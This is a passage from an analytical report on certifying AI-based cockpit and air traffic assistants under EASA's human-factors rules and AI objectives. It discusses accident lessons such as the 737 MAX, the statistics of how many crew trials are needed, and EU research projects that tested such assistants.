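| (d) | The crew can manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect, except errors of manual flying skill | A pilot who accepts the wrong airport can notice and undo it |

Paragraphs (a) to (c) are meant to prevent errors, while (d) covers those that happen anyway. An older version of the guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, gives four ways to satisfy (d). The system can let the crew detect or recover from the error, make its effects obvious and survivable, discourage it with a guard or confirmation step, or make it harmless.

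Until 2023, paragraph (d) applied only "to the extent practicable". EASA explained that it didn't want an engine's shutdown control to have so many guards that a pilot couldn't use it in time. Amendment 28 dropped the phrase. According to EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2022-07* (2022), the change did not alter the rule's substance, but the literal wording is now stricter.

### How much scrutiny, and what evidence

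An applicant can comply with the rule by following AMC 25.1302, its acceptable means of compliance. The applicant first lists everything the crew will use and states specifically what each item is for. EASA gives "enhance situational awareness" as an example of a purpose that needs further explanation, because it fits many different displays. Under HF-02, an AI-based system should reinforce the user's situation awareness. An applicant who only copied that wording as a statement of purpose would not meet the older standard in AMC 25.1302.

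The applicant then sets a level of scrutiny for each item, using three criteria:

- integration, or how far the item and other systems depend on each other in ways that affect how the crew operates the aircraft;
- complexity from the crew's point of view, such as the number of colours, alerts or steps in a task;
- novelty, which the applicant assesses with six questions, for instance whether the item introduces a new function or a new way of interacting with the system.

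The more criteria an item meets, the more evidence the applicant should gather. A wholly unfamiliar function can by itself justify a high level of scrutiny, which the first diversion assistant would probably receive.

These criteria suit an interface better than the model behind it. A neural network with ten million parameters could count as simple if the crew only sees three airport names. For each "no" on novelty, the applicant must identify a reference product, which can be a flight deck the same company has already certified. A maker that retrained its model on another airline's flights could cite its own first version and truthfully answer "no" to all six novelty questions, even if the new model ranked airports quite differently. EASA's AI assurance objectives would still apply to the retrained model, but the novelty questions would give the maker no reason to test it with crews again.

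EASA accepts five main kinds of evidence, which an applicant can combine:

| Evidence | What the applicant provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system that EASA has already approved | Two approved systems may be incompatible on one flight deck |
| Design description | Drawings, layouts or a design philosophy | Often only background for other evidence |
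| Calculation or analysis | For example, an analysis of the pilots' view through the windows | The applicant may have to validate the method |
| Evaluation | A trial in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft that need not match the final design | The result depends on how realistic the equipment and tasks are |
| Test | A trial with equipment that matches the final design | A bench test alone is usually not enough |

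Similarity to an already certified system is weak evidence that a learned model complies, because two models can share a display and still fail in different situations. EASA also does not accept a clean service record as proof of compliance, even for conventional equipment.

For the highest level of scrutiny, EASA favours scenario-based trials, usually with three to five crew members. The applicant includes events likely to prompt errors, such as a failure or an awkward request from air traffic control, without warning the pilots. Observers record hesitations and unusual strategies as well as mistakes, then question the pilots afterwards. Questionnaires alone are never enough, because crews aren't aware of all their own errors. EASA considers it unfeasible to set an acceptable frequency of errors, so the applicant analyses each one and decides whether to change the design, the procedures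 or the training.

### Alerts

A separate specification, CS 25.1322, covers alerts and ranks them by urgency. A warning is for conditions the crew must notice and act on immediately, a caution for conditions they must notice immediately and act on later, and an advisory for conditions they must notice and may need to act on later. Warnings are red and cautions amber or yellow, and both must get the crew's attention through at least two senses. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts.

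"Vehicle on runway" is clearly a warning, but a message under HF-05 that proposes a better descent than the captain's is harder to classify. EASA defines an alert as an indication of a non-normal condition, and a legal but inefficient descent is a normal one. Applicants would do best to keep such proposals out of the alerting system, because crews may otherwise start to treat alerts as suggestions.

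### Where EASA thinks the framework is enough

In Issue 02, EASA relies on existing interface rules for Level 1A. It calls CS 25.1302 and its guidance "a valid initial framework" for all of Level 1, but adds the explainability objectives from Level 1B upward. For Level 2, it builds on that framework by adapting some existing requirements and writing some new objectives.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, would put the main break slightly higher. It suggests that AI stops being just more automation somewhere between Levels 2A and 2B. That seems right for authority and teamwork, but a Level 1B assistant can already give advice that the crew cannot reconstruct, so EASA has good reason to start adding objectives there.

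Helicopters have equivalent rules, and EASA applies the same requirement to gas airships and vertical take-off aircraft through special conditions. Air traffic management has no such design rule, although a service provider must assess the safety of any change to its system, including the human elements. EASA refers applicants to existing methods from EUROCONTROL and SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme. The maker of the Alicante runway assistant would therefore have no older design rule to build on, and the AI objectives would have to cover what CS 25.1302 covers as well as the issues specific to AI.

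CS 25.1302 covers only cockpit equipment used by pilots, so it also does not cover maintenance staff, such as an inspector who uses AI to look for damage in X-ray images.

### The two regimes compared

| | Conventional equipment | AI-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Engineers specify it in advance | It comes from training data, within a specified operational design domain |
| Information for the crew | What the system is doing and will do next | Also the reasons for its output |
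| Task sharing | The designer decides what the automation can do, and airline procedures largely settle who uses it and when | The designer also sets the task allocation patterns, and at Level 2B the system may change the pattern in flight |
| Errors | The equipment helps the crew notice and correct them | At Level 2B the system also assesses the crew's decisions |

The first row seems to put machine learning in conflict with paragraph (c), which requires predictable behaviour. In EASA's older explanation, behaviour is predictable if the crew can remember enough about what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. Crews can't predict which airport the diversion assistant will recommend, and they would have little need for the assistant if they could.

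Pilots check the output of a conventional flight management computer rather than predict it exactly. When it calculates where to begin the descent, for example, they use a rule of thumb of about three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet to lose. The computer is predictable enough because its answer is easy to check and it fails in familiar ways. An AI diversion assistant could meet the same standard if the crew knew what it would never do, such as recommend a runway that is too short, and could check the rest. True explanations would then make up for some of the lost predictability.

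EASA's objectives on information borrow heavily from its older guidance. EXP-11's tests for explanations, that users can perceive, understand and act on them, come from the guidance on paragraph (b), which applies them to all information for the crew. EASA also already expects displays for automated systems to show what the system is doing, what it is trying to do, and what it will do next. A conventional system should notify the crew when it is close to the limits of its authority, much as an AI-based system should when it nears the edge of its operational design domain.

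EXP-12 adds a justification, meaning an argument that the crew can disagree with, such as "Shannon is better because its runway is longer". The older guidance also required that the crew know what a system is doing "and why", but the reason was usually a cause, such as a mode the pilot had selected ("The aircraft is descending because you armed the approach"). In the corresponding passage of the 2023 guidance, EASA replaced "and why" with a reference to what the crew did to switch the behaviour on or off.

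EASA was more sceptical about training in its older guidance than in its AI guidance. In the older guidance, it admitted that certifiers had sometimes accepted designs known to contribute to errors on the assumption that training or procedures would compensate, and said this was often inappropriate. The AI guidance counts what pilots learn in training as latent explainability. That is reasonable for general knowledge about the system, but an applicant shouldn't use a training course to excuse a misleading display.

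The objectives on task sharing differ less from conventional certification than they appear to, because designers have always decided which functions to automate. AMC 25.1302 requires the applicant to show that pilots can do the tasks left to them within an acceptable workload, including after a failure. Procedures specify which pilot engages the autopilot and who monitors it. The new element comes at Level 2B, where the allocation of tasks can change in ways that no procedure has fixed in advance. A trial would have to test the changes between allocations as well as each allocation.

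The objectives differ most from conventional certification in how they treat errors. EASA notes that conventional systems often can't detect whether an action is wrong, because they "cannot know the intent of the flight crew". If a pilot selects the wrong heading, the equipment displays it and the pilot has to notice the mistake. HF-05 and HF-07 require much more, since a system has to work out what the descent plan is before it can identify it as suboptimal.

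Conventional cockpits already have alerts that contradict the crew. A take-off configuration warning sounds if the pilots apply power with the flaps in the wrong position, and a terrain warning tells them to pull up. Both compare the aircraft's state with a fixed limit, without inferring what the captain is trying to achieve. HF-07 alerts based only on known limits would be similar to these warnings.

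### Mode confusion

Pilots misunderstood the software in the computerised cockpits of the 1980s and 1990s, even though engineers had specified every line of it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that these cockpits initially led to a spate of "automation-assisted accidents". Many involved mode confusion, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

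In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One control set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, a descent of about 800 feet a minute. In the other mode, the same digits commanded 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the rate. AMC 25.1302 still uses this pair of settings as its example of a control whose function the crew must clearly understand.

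An Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013. Its autothrottle could normally add power if the aircraft became too slow, but not in the mode the pilot had unintentionally activated. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft hit a sea wall. Three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach, but also cited the complexity of the automation and how Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it.

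EASA had noticed the same exception two years earlier while certifying the Boeing 787, which had a similar autothrottle. It recommended that Boeing remove the inconsistency, but didn't treat it as a failure to comply and approved the design. Automation can evidently behave as specified and still surprise a trained crew.

These cases weaken the contrast between specified and learned behaviour but do not remove it. Once someone had found the exception in the autothrottle, engineers could state it in a sentence, teach it to pilots and rewrite the code. A neural network's exceptions may have no simple description. If the diversion assistant ranks airports badly in some combination of wind, fuel and traffic, the maker may find a few examples without learning the full range of conditions that cause the problem.

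### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed

Neither of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved machine learning. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. A miscalibrated sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and another false reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

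Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it, if necessary by switching off the electric trim that moves it. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the test moved the tail without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, published by the NTSB in September 2019, reported this omission. In a real flight, that fault would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts.

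The pilots on the accident flights had to identify the trim problem amid all of this. Another crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the trim. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators added that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines, so the problem went beyond one company's carelessness.

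In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, rather than the usually assumed four, and had found the result catastrophic. One slow response is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to run more trials. Boeing instead left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

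Following CS 25.1302 might not have exposed the problem with MCAS on the 737 MAX. EASA's older guidance on system behaviour excluded systems that run in the background with little or no human interaction, and Boeing intended MCAS to be one of these. The 2023 version excludes them only while they work normally, which is an improvement. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023) attributes the revision to experience from certification projects and to alignment with the newer helicopter rules, and EASA doesn't connect the change with the 737 MAX.

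More fundamentally, conventional certification treats pilots in two incompatible ways. In AMC 25.1302, EASA says that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors, and it keeps evidence about those errors separate from system safety assessments. Yet a safety assessment may depend on such a prediction, as Boeing's did. The maker of a diversion assistant would make a similar prediction if it argued that two pilots will catch a bad recommendation.

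The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then other manufacturers, to re-examine safety assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider every alert a failure could produce. It also asked for better ways to validate such assumptions, and for design standards for diagnostic tools that help crews see which failure matters most.

Regulators required changes to the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 and EASA did so in January 2021. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it with the column. Pilots must also train for an MCAS malfunction in a simulator. EASA lets crews silence a false stall warning by pulling its circuit breaker, although AMC 25.1302's examples of using equipment in ways its designer didn't plan include using a circuit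 breaker as a switch.

In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA. The law also set a deadline after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners without a modern alerting system. Two years later, Congress exempted the remaining 737 MAX versions from this requirement in return for other safety improvements.

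The diagnostic tools the NTSB wanted resemble what EASA describes in HF-06 and HF-31, under which an AI-based system should identify a failure, its cause and its consequences. A message such as "Left sensor wrong. False stall warning. Switch off electric trim" might have saved both aircraft. The same message would be deadly if the aircraft were stalling. An applicant would have to test both cases on crews who don't know whether the stall is real, with the column shaking and all the other alerts sounding.

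## Whether an applicant can show that the objectives are met

A trial with the control column shaking and every alert sounding would give an applicant useful evidence, but EASA has not said how many crews should take part or how many must respond correctly. Nor has it specified these numbers for many of the AI objectives, although an applicant could check some of those objectives without a crew.

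### What it would take to check an objective

EASA doesn't sort its objectives by the evidence they need. A rough sorting looks like this:

| How to check | Examples | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the design | HF-21 (users can turn off natural speech), EXP-16 (more detail on request), HF-34 (users know that failure logs exist) | The function exists and works |
| Measure in trials | EXP-11 (clear explanations), HF-02 (better situation awareness), HF-18 (no response to unintended gestures) | Crews, or the system, get it right often enough |
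| No agreed pass criterion | EXP-17 (valid explanations), HF-05 (identifying suboptimal strategies), HF-07 (detecting poor decisions) | Unclear until somebody defines success |

Most of HF-21 is simple to check. An inspector turns off natural speech and checks that messages now appear on a screen, that the system confirms the change, and that speech can be turned on again. But EASA also expects the system to track how well it understands speech and to announce when it is about to stop using speech. An applicant would need a trial with noise and hurried pilots to show whether that announcement comes early enough.

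To show that EXP-11 is met, an applicant needs to involve people from the start. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), from an EU research project, describes a planning tool for drone operators that colours a map by the risk of collision. Blue marks areas where the tool has no traffic data, so the risk there is unknown. The Spanish aviation authority, which reviewed the tool, was concerned that operators could misread these areas as low-risk. An applicant could ask 50 operators to plan a flight on the map and count how many choose a route through a blue area believing it is safe.

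For HF-02, the applicant can pause a simulator and question the pilots, who should answer better with the system than without it. EASA has set no pass mark for either objective, so the applicant would have to agree on one with the agency. But deciding whether 95 per cent is enough is easier than deciding what to count.

EXP-17 and HF-07 lack even that, because EASA hasn't defined a valid explanation or given a testable standard for a poor decision.

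One of the ethics objectives, ET-02, is even harder to meet. The applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". Nobody can show that there is no such risk, because people may rely too much on any assistant good enough to be useful. The draft wording from November 2025 would make the objective easier to meet, but only by leaving out over-reliance, the part that matters most in a cockpit.

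EASA proposes in NPA 2025-07 to turn the guidance into detailed specifications, which makes the need for the missing criteria more urgent. Published summaries of the draft mention no such criteria, though the means of compliance could still provide them.

### Which objectives apply at each AI level

Chapter D of Issue 02 lists every objective with the AI levels at which it applies. For the objectives on end users, EASA's explanatory text gives roughly this pattern:

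| AI level | Objectives on end users |
|---|---|
| 1A | Existing rules for interfaces |
| 1B | EXP-10 to EXP-19 |
| 2A | The same, plus human-factors objectives that suit a fixed division of work, such as HF-04 on cross-checks and HF-27 on teamwork errors |
| 2B | All of these, plus the objectives on shared awareness, negotiation and changes to the task allocation |

HF-10 to HF-23 apply only if the system uses speech or gestures, so an applicant whose diversion assistant uses a touchscreen instead could skip them. EXP-09, on recording data, is part of development explainability, which EASA expects to be needed at every level.

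Chapter D also grades each objective by assurance level. Depending on how critical the component is, the applicant should satisfy the objective, should satisfy it "with independence" (someone other than the developer checks it), or may choose whether to satisfy it.

The diversion assistant, at Level 1B, has to meet EXP-17 but not HF-05 or HF-07. A virtual co-pilot at Level 2B would have to meet nearly all the objectives that have no agreed criterion. What an applicant has to prove is therefore less clear for systems that share more authority.

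### The case that some objectives cannot be evidenced

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. To show that a system meets an objective, the applicant needs a measurable criterion.
2. The test has to involve people who resemble the eventual users, in realistic conditions.
3. It has to include enough of the rare situations in which the AI fails.
4. The system in service has to be the same as the system in the test.
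5. For objectives such as EXP-17 and HF-07, applicants can't satisfy all four conditions.
6. So no applicant can show that a system meets those objectives.

The lack of a criterion is the easiest of these problems to solve, because an applicant can propose one. SafeTeam also built an assistant that predicts unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or with the flaps wrongly set. Airlines set limits for a stable approach in advance and require a go-around if the aircraft is outside them at a certain height. Continuing the approach would break the airline's own rule and so count as a poor decision. An applicant could agree with EASA on a list of such rules and use it to test whether the system meets HF-07. This would be better than having no test, although it would cover only the decisions those rules address.

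Finding representative users mostly takes money and effort. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which reviewed two of SafeTeam's assistants, found that the approach model had learned from the Airbus A320 flights of a few airlines, and that an assistant for en-route controllers did not account for different procedures in the London and Scottish regions or for a controller's experience. A maker can fix both problems by collecting more data and recruiting more widely. But people in a simulator know they are in a test and expect something to go wrong, which a maker can't easily fix.

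Rare failures are a bigger problem, and the first difficulty is choosing which ones to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a method for finding them early in the design. The analyst draws a diagram of what the human and the AI each observe, decide and do, and marks every point where one passes information to the other. At each point, the analyst asks six questions about the AI's output, such as whether a small change in the input could greatly change the output and whether the output gets worse gradually near the edge of the design domain. The analyst also asks whether the person might use the output in a way the designer didn't intend, and then traces the effects of each failure through the diagram.

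Larwood and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical AI that recommends a landing sequence. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. Their analysis identifies two failures that an applicant could easily introduce in a trial. In one, the recommended sequence keeps changing, and in the other, the controller can't make sense of it in time. They tested the method on paper, without controllers. It produces a list of failures to test, but it doesn't estimate how often each will happen, and the list leaves out any failure that nobody thought of.

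EASA's draft rules would not let a certified model keep learning in operation, which helps to meet the requirement that the system stays the same. But HF-07 and ET-02 concern the human and the AI together, and crews may check less after a long run of good recommendations. A trial before approval therefore tests people when they are probably at their most careful. Conditions can also change, and the CAA found no mechanism in the en-route assistant for detecting that its forecasts had become less reliable.

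An applicant can produce real evidence by defining a criterion, recruiting suitable crews and planting plausible failures, so the sceptic's conclusion is too strong. But the applicant can't realistically show before approval that crews will almost never miss an error.

### How many trials it would take

Suppose an applicant plants a bad recommendation in each trial, and every crew catches it. If crews in fact miss a share *q* of such errors, the chance that *n* independent crews all catch theirs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The applicant can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below *q* once that chance is 5 per cent or less, which requires

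*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*).

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed if no crew misses the error | Trials needed if one crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Crews miss fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Crews miss fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Crews miss fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Real studies are mostly at the low end of this range. Trials of conventional flight decks usually involve three to five crews. Zhang and colleagues tested their diversion assistant on 32 pilots in four groups of eight. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, tried out another cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots. If each crew or pilot in tests of these sizes had faced one planted error and caught it, the results would have been:

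| Independent trials, with no errors missed | Highest miss rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 32 | 9% |

A perfect score from eight pilots would thus be compatible with crews missing almost a third of the errors.

Giving each crew several errors helps less than it seems to, because a careful crew tends to be careful every time. If each crew faces *m* errors, the number of trials is worth only about

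*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones, where *ρ* measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 crews, ten errors each and *ρ* = 0.2, the 300 trials are worth about 107. A perfect score would then support a claim of fewer than 2.8 per cent missed, rather than fewer than 1 per cent. By the third planted error, the crews would also be suspicious of everything on the display.

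A good system can easily fail a test like this. If crews miss 5 per cent of errors, the claim of "fewer than 10 per cent" is true, but the chance that all 29 crews would catch their errors is only about 23 per cent. Unless the applicant was lucky, it would have to run a larger trial.

Small trials become more useful when the AI is rarely wrong. If the diversion assistant makes a bad recommendation in one diversion in 1,000, and crews miss fewer than 10 per cent of those, bad recommendations would send fewer than one diversion in 10,000 to a bad airport. Testing the model is also faster than testing people. A computer could run 2,995 simulated diversions overnight, whereas the same number of half-hour sessions with crews would take about 1,500 hours of simulator time.

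The multiplication is valid only if crews catch the assistant's real errors as often as they catch planted ones. The real errors may occur mostly in storms, when traffic is heavy and pilots are busy. A crew that catches 95 per cent of planted errors on a quiet afternoon might miss half of the real ones.

### The precedent of conventional approval

The best reply to the sceptic is that the same standard would deny certification to every airliner flying today. EASA approves conventional flight decks on the basis of design reviews, small trials and expert judgement, and has never required a probability of crew error.

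Small trials are also good at finding common problems, which is what certifiers mainly use them for. A display that confuses 30 per cent of crews has about an 83 per cent chance of confusing at least one crew in a trial of five. The designer can then change the display without estimating the rate. But a trial of the same size has only about a 5 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one crew in 100.

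This reply is convincing for many AI objectives. Experienced test pilots can judge well whether a message is readable or a gesture makes sense, because such questions are familiar to them. They have much less experience with learned systems whose errors look as plausible as their correct answers, so their judgement deserves less weight on EXP-17 or HF-07.

The precedent also doesn't settle what an applicant may assume in a safety assessment. According to FlightGlobal, EASA accepts that flight crew actions may reduce the consequences of a failure. But it adds that whether those actions have the expected effect "directly affects the classification" of the failure, and so the safety objectives the design has to meet. Manufacturers have to predict how pilots will recognise, interpret and respond to the failure, and what further errors they might make. Wrong predictions of this kind contributed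 to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

The maker of the diversion assistant can therefore use the usual process to support a claim that crews understand the display, because that claim is about the quality of the design. But five crews can't support a claim that level C is enough because crews will catch a bad recommendation, since that depends on how often they catch one.

An applicant who can't run hundreds of trials would do better to depend less on the second claim. Before the crew sees the list, conventional software could remove any airport whose runway is too short or that the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to reach. A missed error would then usually lead to an inconvenient airport rather than a dangerous one.

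EASA's guidance on risk mitigation, which covers monitors and conventional backups, could also help an applicant that only partly meets EXP-17. EASA doesn't extend this option to the human-factors objectives in general, so an applicant that can't fully meet HF-07 has no equivalent option.

### What projects have tried so far

EASA's use cases are of limited help to applicants as examples to follow. Issue 02 describes them as demonstrators for verifying the objectives but says that they apply the guidelines only partially. Eight of them take up two pages in total. The longest, at 26 pages, is about predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend. EASA gives a closely related tool as an example of Level 1A, where the human-factors objectives don't apply.

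HAIKU, an EU research project, went further by writing its own checklist. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements, of which 51 are shared with EASA's guidance. Many of the others cover matters largely outside EASA's focus, such as staffing, new skills and whether users will accept the system. The project applied the list to three prototypes between December 2023 and January 2025, usually in a day-long session with the design team:

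- a cockpit assistant that directs a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments
- a diversion assistant that offers three airports
- an assistant that takes over repetitive tasks from a tower controller, who can veto its actions

The review of the startle assistant raised 27 issues. Among other things, the team looked again at how the display shows whether the assistant is on, whether it might interfere with other alerts in an emergency, and how to keep the pilot aware of the wider situation. The team also decided to measure workload. Many of the questions on training and organisation had no answer yet because the designs weren't far enough along.

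HAIKU also ran simulations with licensed pilots and controllers, and the review of the startle assistant informed a second round. The design teams found the checklist useful, which is good evidence that it helps designers find problems. However, a list of issues does not measure whether pilots perform better. Most of the objectives that are hard to provide evidence for need more than a thorough inspection like this one.

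SafeTeam came closer to measuring behaviour. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the project's main result as a three-phase framework: understanding the system through task analysis and interviews, applying design principles for safe teamwork, and assessing the design. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested the approach assistant with several airline pilots in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich, using performance measures chosen in advance. The SafeTeam Consortium reports that the results support a safety benefit, especially in how well pilots complied with the rule to go around.

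Go-around compliance is a better measure than a trust rating because it compares what pilots did with a known standard. But a test with several pilots can only suggest that the assistant helps, and can't establish how often pilots would follow a wrong prediction.

The pilots in SafeTeam's focus groups were less enthusiastic. They said that they usually recognise an unstable approach and know what to do about it, so the assistant would be nice to have but wouldn't change their decisions. An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Evaluation of an Approach Stabilization Advisory system in a B737 full flight simulator*, 15 commercial pilots each flew four approaches in conditions designed to make the approaches unstable, and perceived only half of the unstable ones as critical. A pilot can notice that an approach is unstable without considering it critical, so both findings may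 be true. Still, an applicant shouldn't rely on interviews to find out what pilots notice.

The CAA suggested comparing pilots' own assessments of stability with the model's predictions. This would be an easy and informative test because the flight data can show which was right. After reviewing all three assistants with its Spanish counterpart, the CAA concluded that it was too early to take a regulatory position. It wanted a formal review closer to live trials, once the systems were more mature.

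SafeOPS, a related project under the EU's air traffic research programme, developed models to predict go-arounds from flight data so that tower controllers could prepare for them. Such a tool is awkward to test because go-arounds happen only a few times in 1,000 approaches. A simulation has to include far more of them than controllers normally see, and controllers who expect a go-around in every session will probably pay more attention to the warning than they would at work.

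DLR's trial was part of JARVIS, the EU project on digital assistants. The 21 pilots flew in a simulator in autumn 2025 with an assistant that helps them follow air traffic control's instructions. DLR studied the assistant's effect on workload, situation awareness and decisions, and asked how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it enough. These are sensible questions for HF-02 and EXP-13. A trial of this size can detect a large change in workload but would be much too small to establish how often pilots miss the assistant's errors.

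### One pilot in the cruise

The most relevant attempt to compare a new kind of crew with two pilots didn't depend on AI. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots work during take-off and landing, but one flies alone in the cruise while the other rests. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, led a study of the idea for EASA that finished in 2025. The researchers developed a framework for assessing the risks. They identified the hazards of leaving one pilot at the controls, compared the operation with today's two-pilot flights, and considered what could reduce the added risk.

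They found several reasons why nobody could yet show that this is as safe as having two pilots in current cockpits. A lone pilot can become drowsy or incapacitated without anyone noticing at once. The resting pilot may be groggy for some time after waking, just when an emergency requires quick thinking. While one pilot rests, nobody cross-checks the pilot who is flying, and going to the toilet becomes a safety problem.

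This means that the available evidence couldn't establish that the operation is as safe, not that it is less safe. Under aviation rules, the applicant has to show that it is as safe. The maker of a virtual co-pilot would be in the same position, because HF-27 calls for revised procedures that are at least as effective as those of two humans.

Showing equivalence takes even more trials than showing a low miss rate. Suppose two human pilots miss 5 per cent of planted errors, and the applicant wants to show that a pilot with an AI misses at most two percentage points more. If the two teams are equally good, the applicant would need roughly 1,500 planted errors for each team to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the margin is met with 95 per cent confidence. A comparison with 20 crews on each side could reveal that the AI team is much worse, but finding no difference would be very weak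 evidence that the teams are equivalent.

### What recordings could add after approval

Some of the missing evidence can come only from real flights. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide the means to record what the AI did and how the user interacted with it. EASA has three uses in mind:

| Who uses the data | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The airline or other operator | Monitor whether people use the system safely | Flight data monitoring, which some large aeroplanes already require |
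| The applicant | Check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold | Comparing the weather in service with the weather in the training data |
| Accident investigators | Reconstruct what happened | A crash-protected recorder |

Recording should start automatically, no later than when the AI begins operating. The data should be detailed enough to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, identify each deviation from expected behaviour and follow trends. For investigations, the data should also show when communication or cooperation between the user and the system got worse.

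Under a related objective, SA-03, the applicant sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For example, the maker of the diversion assistant could commit to a review if, of the first ten recommendations that turned out to be poor, crews had accepted more than two. Service experience could then refute the claim about crews.

EASA doesn't explicitly require anyone to count this, however. It focuses on deviations from the system's expected behaviour, and a crew accepting a plausible but poor recommendation may not look like a deviation. Someone would have to review the diversions afterwards and decide which recommendations were poor, using only the information available at the time. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which could at least indicate where to look.

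The evidence would also come in slowly. Suppose a large airline makes 200,000 flights a year, one in 500 diverts, and the assistant gives bad advice in one diversion in 20. The airline would record 20 bad recommendations a year and need 15 years to reach 299. Ten such airlines sharing their data could do it in 18 months. If the assistant were wrong only once in 1,000 diversions, the ten airlines would together record about four cases a year. A more reliable assistant would therefore provide less evidence of whether crews would catch its errors, though each crew would also be less likely to meet one.

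The applicant can begin collecting some of this evidence before approval by running the assistant in the background on real flights, without showing its recommendations to the crew. This would measure how often the model is wrong at no risk to passengers, but not whether a crew would have followed the bad advice, so the first flights with the display switched on would still be partly an experiment. An airline could limit the risk by starting with a few specially trained crews on routes with plenty of good airports, and by having its operations centre check each recommendation independently.
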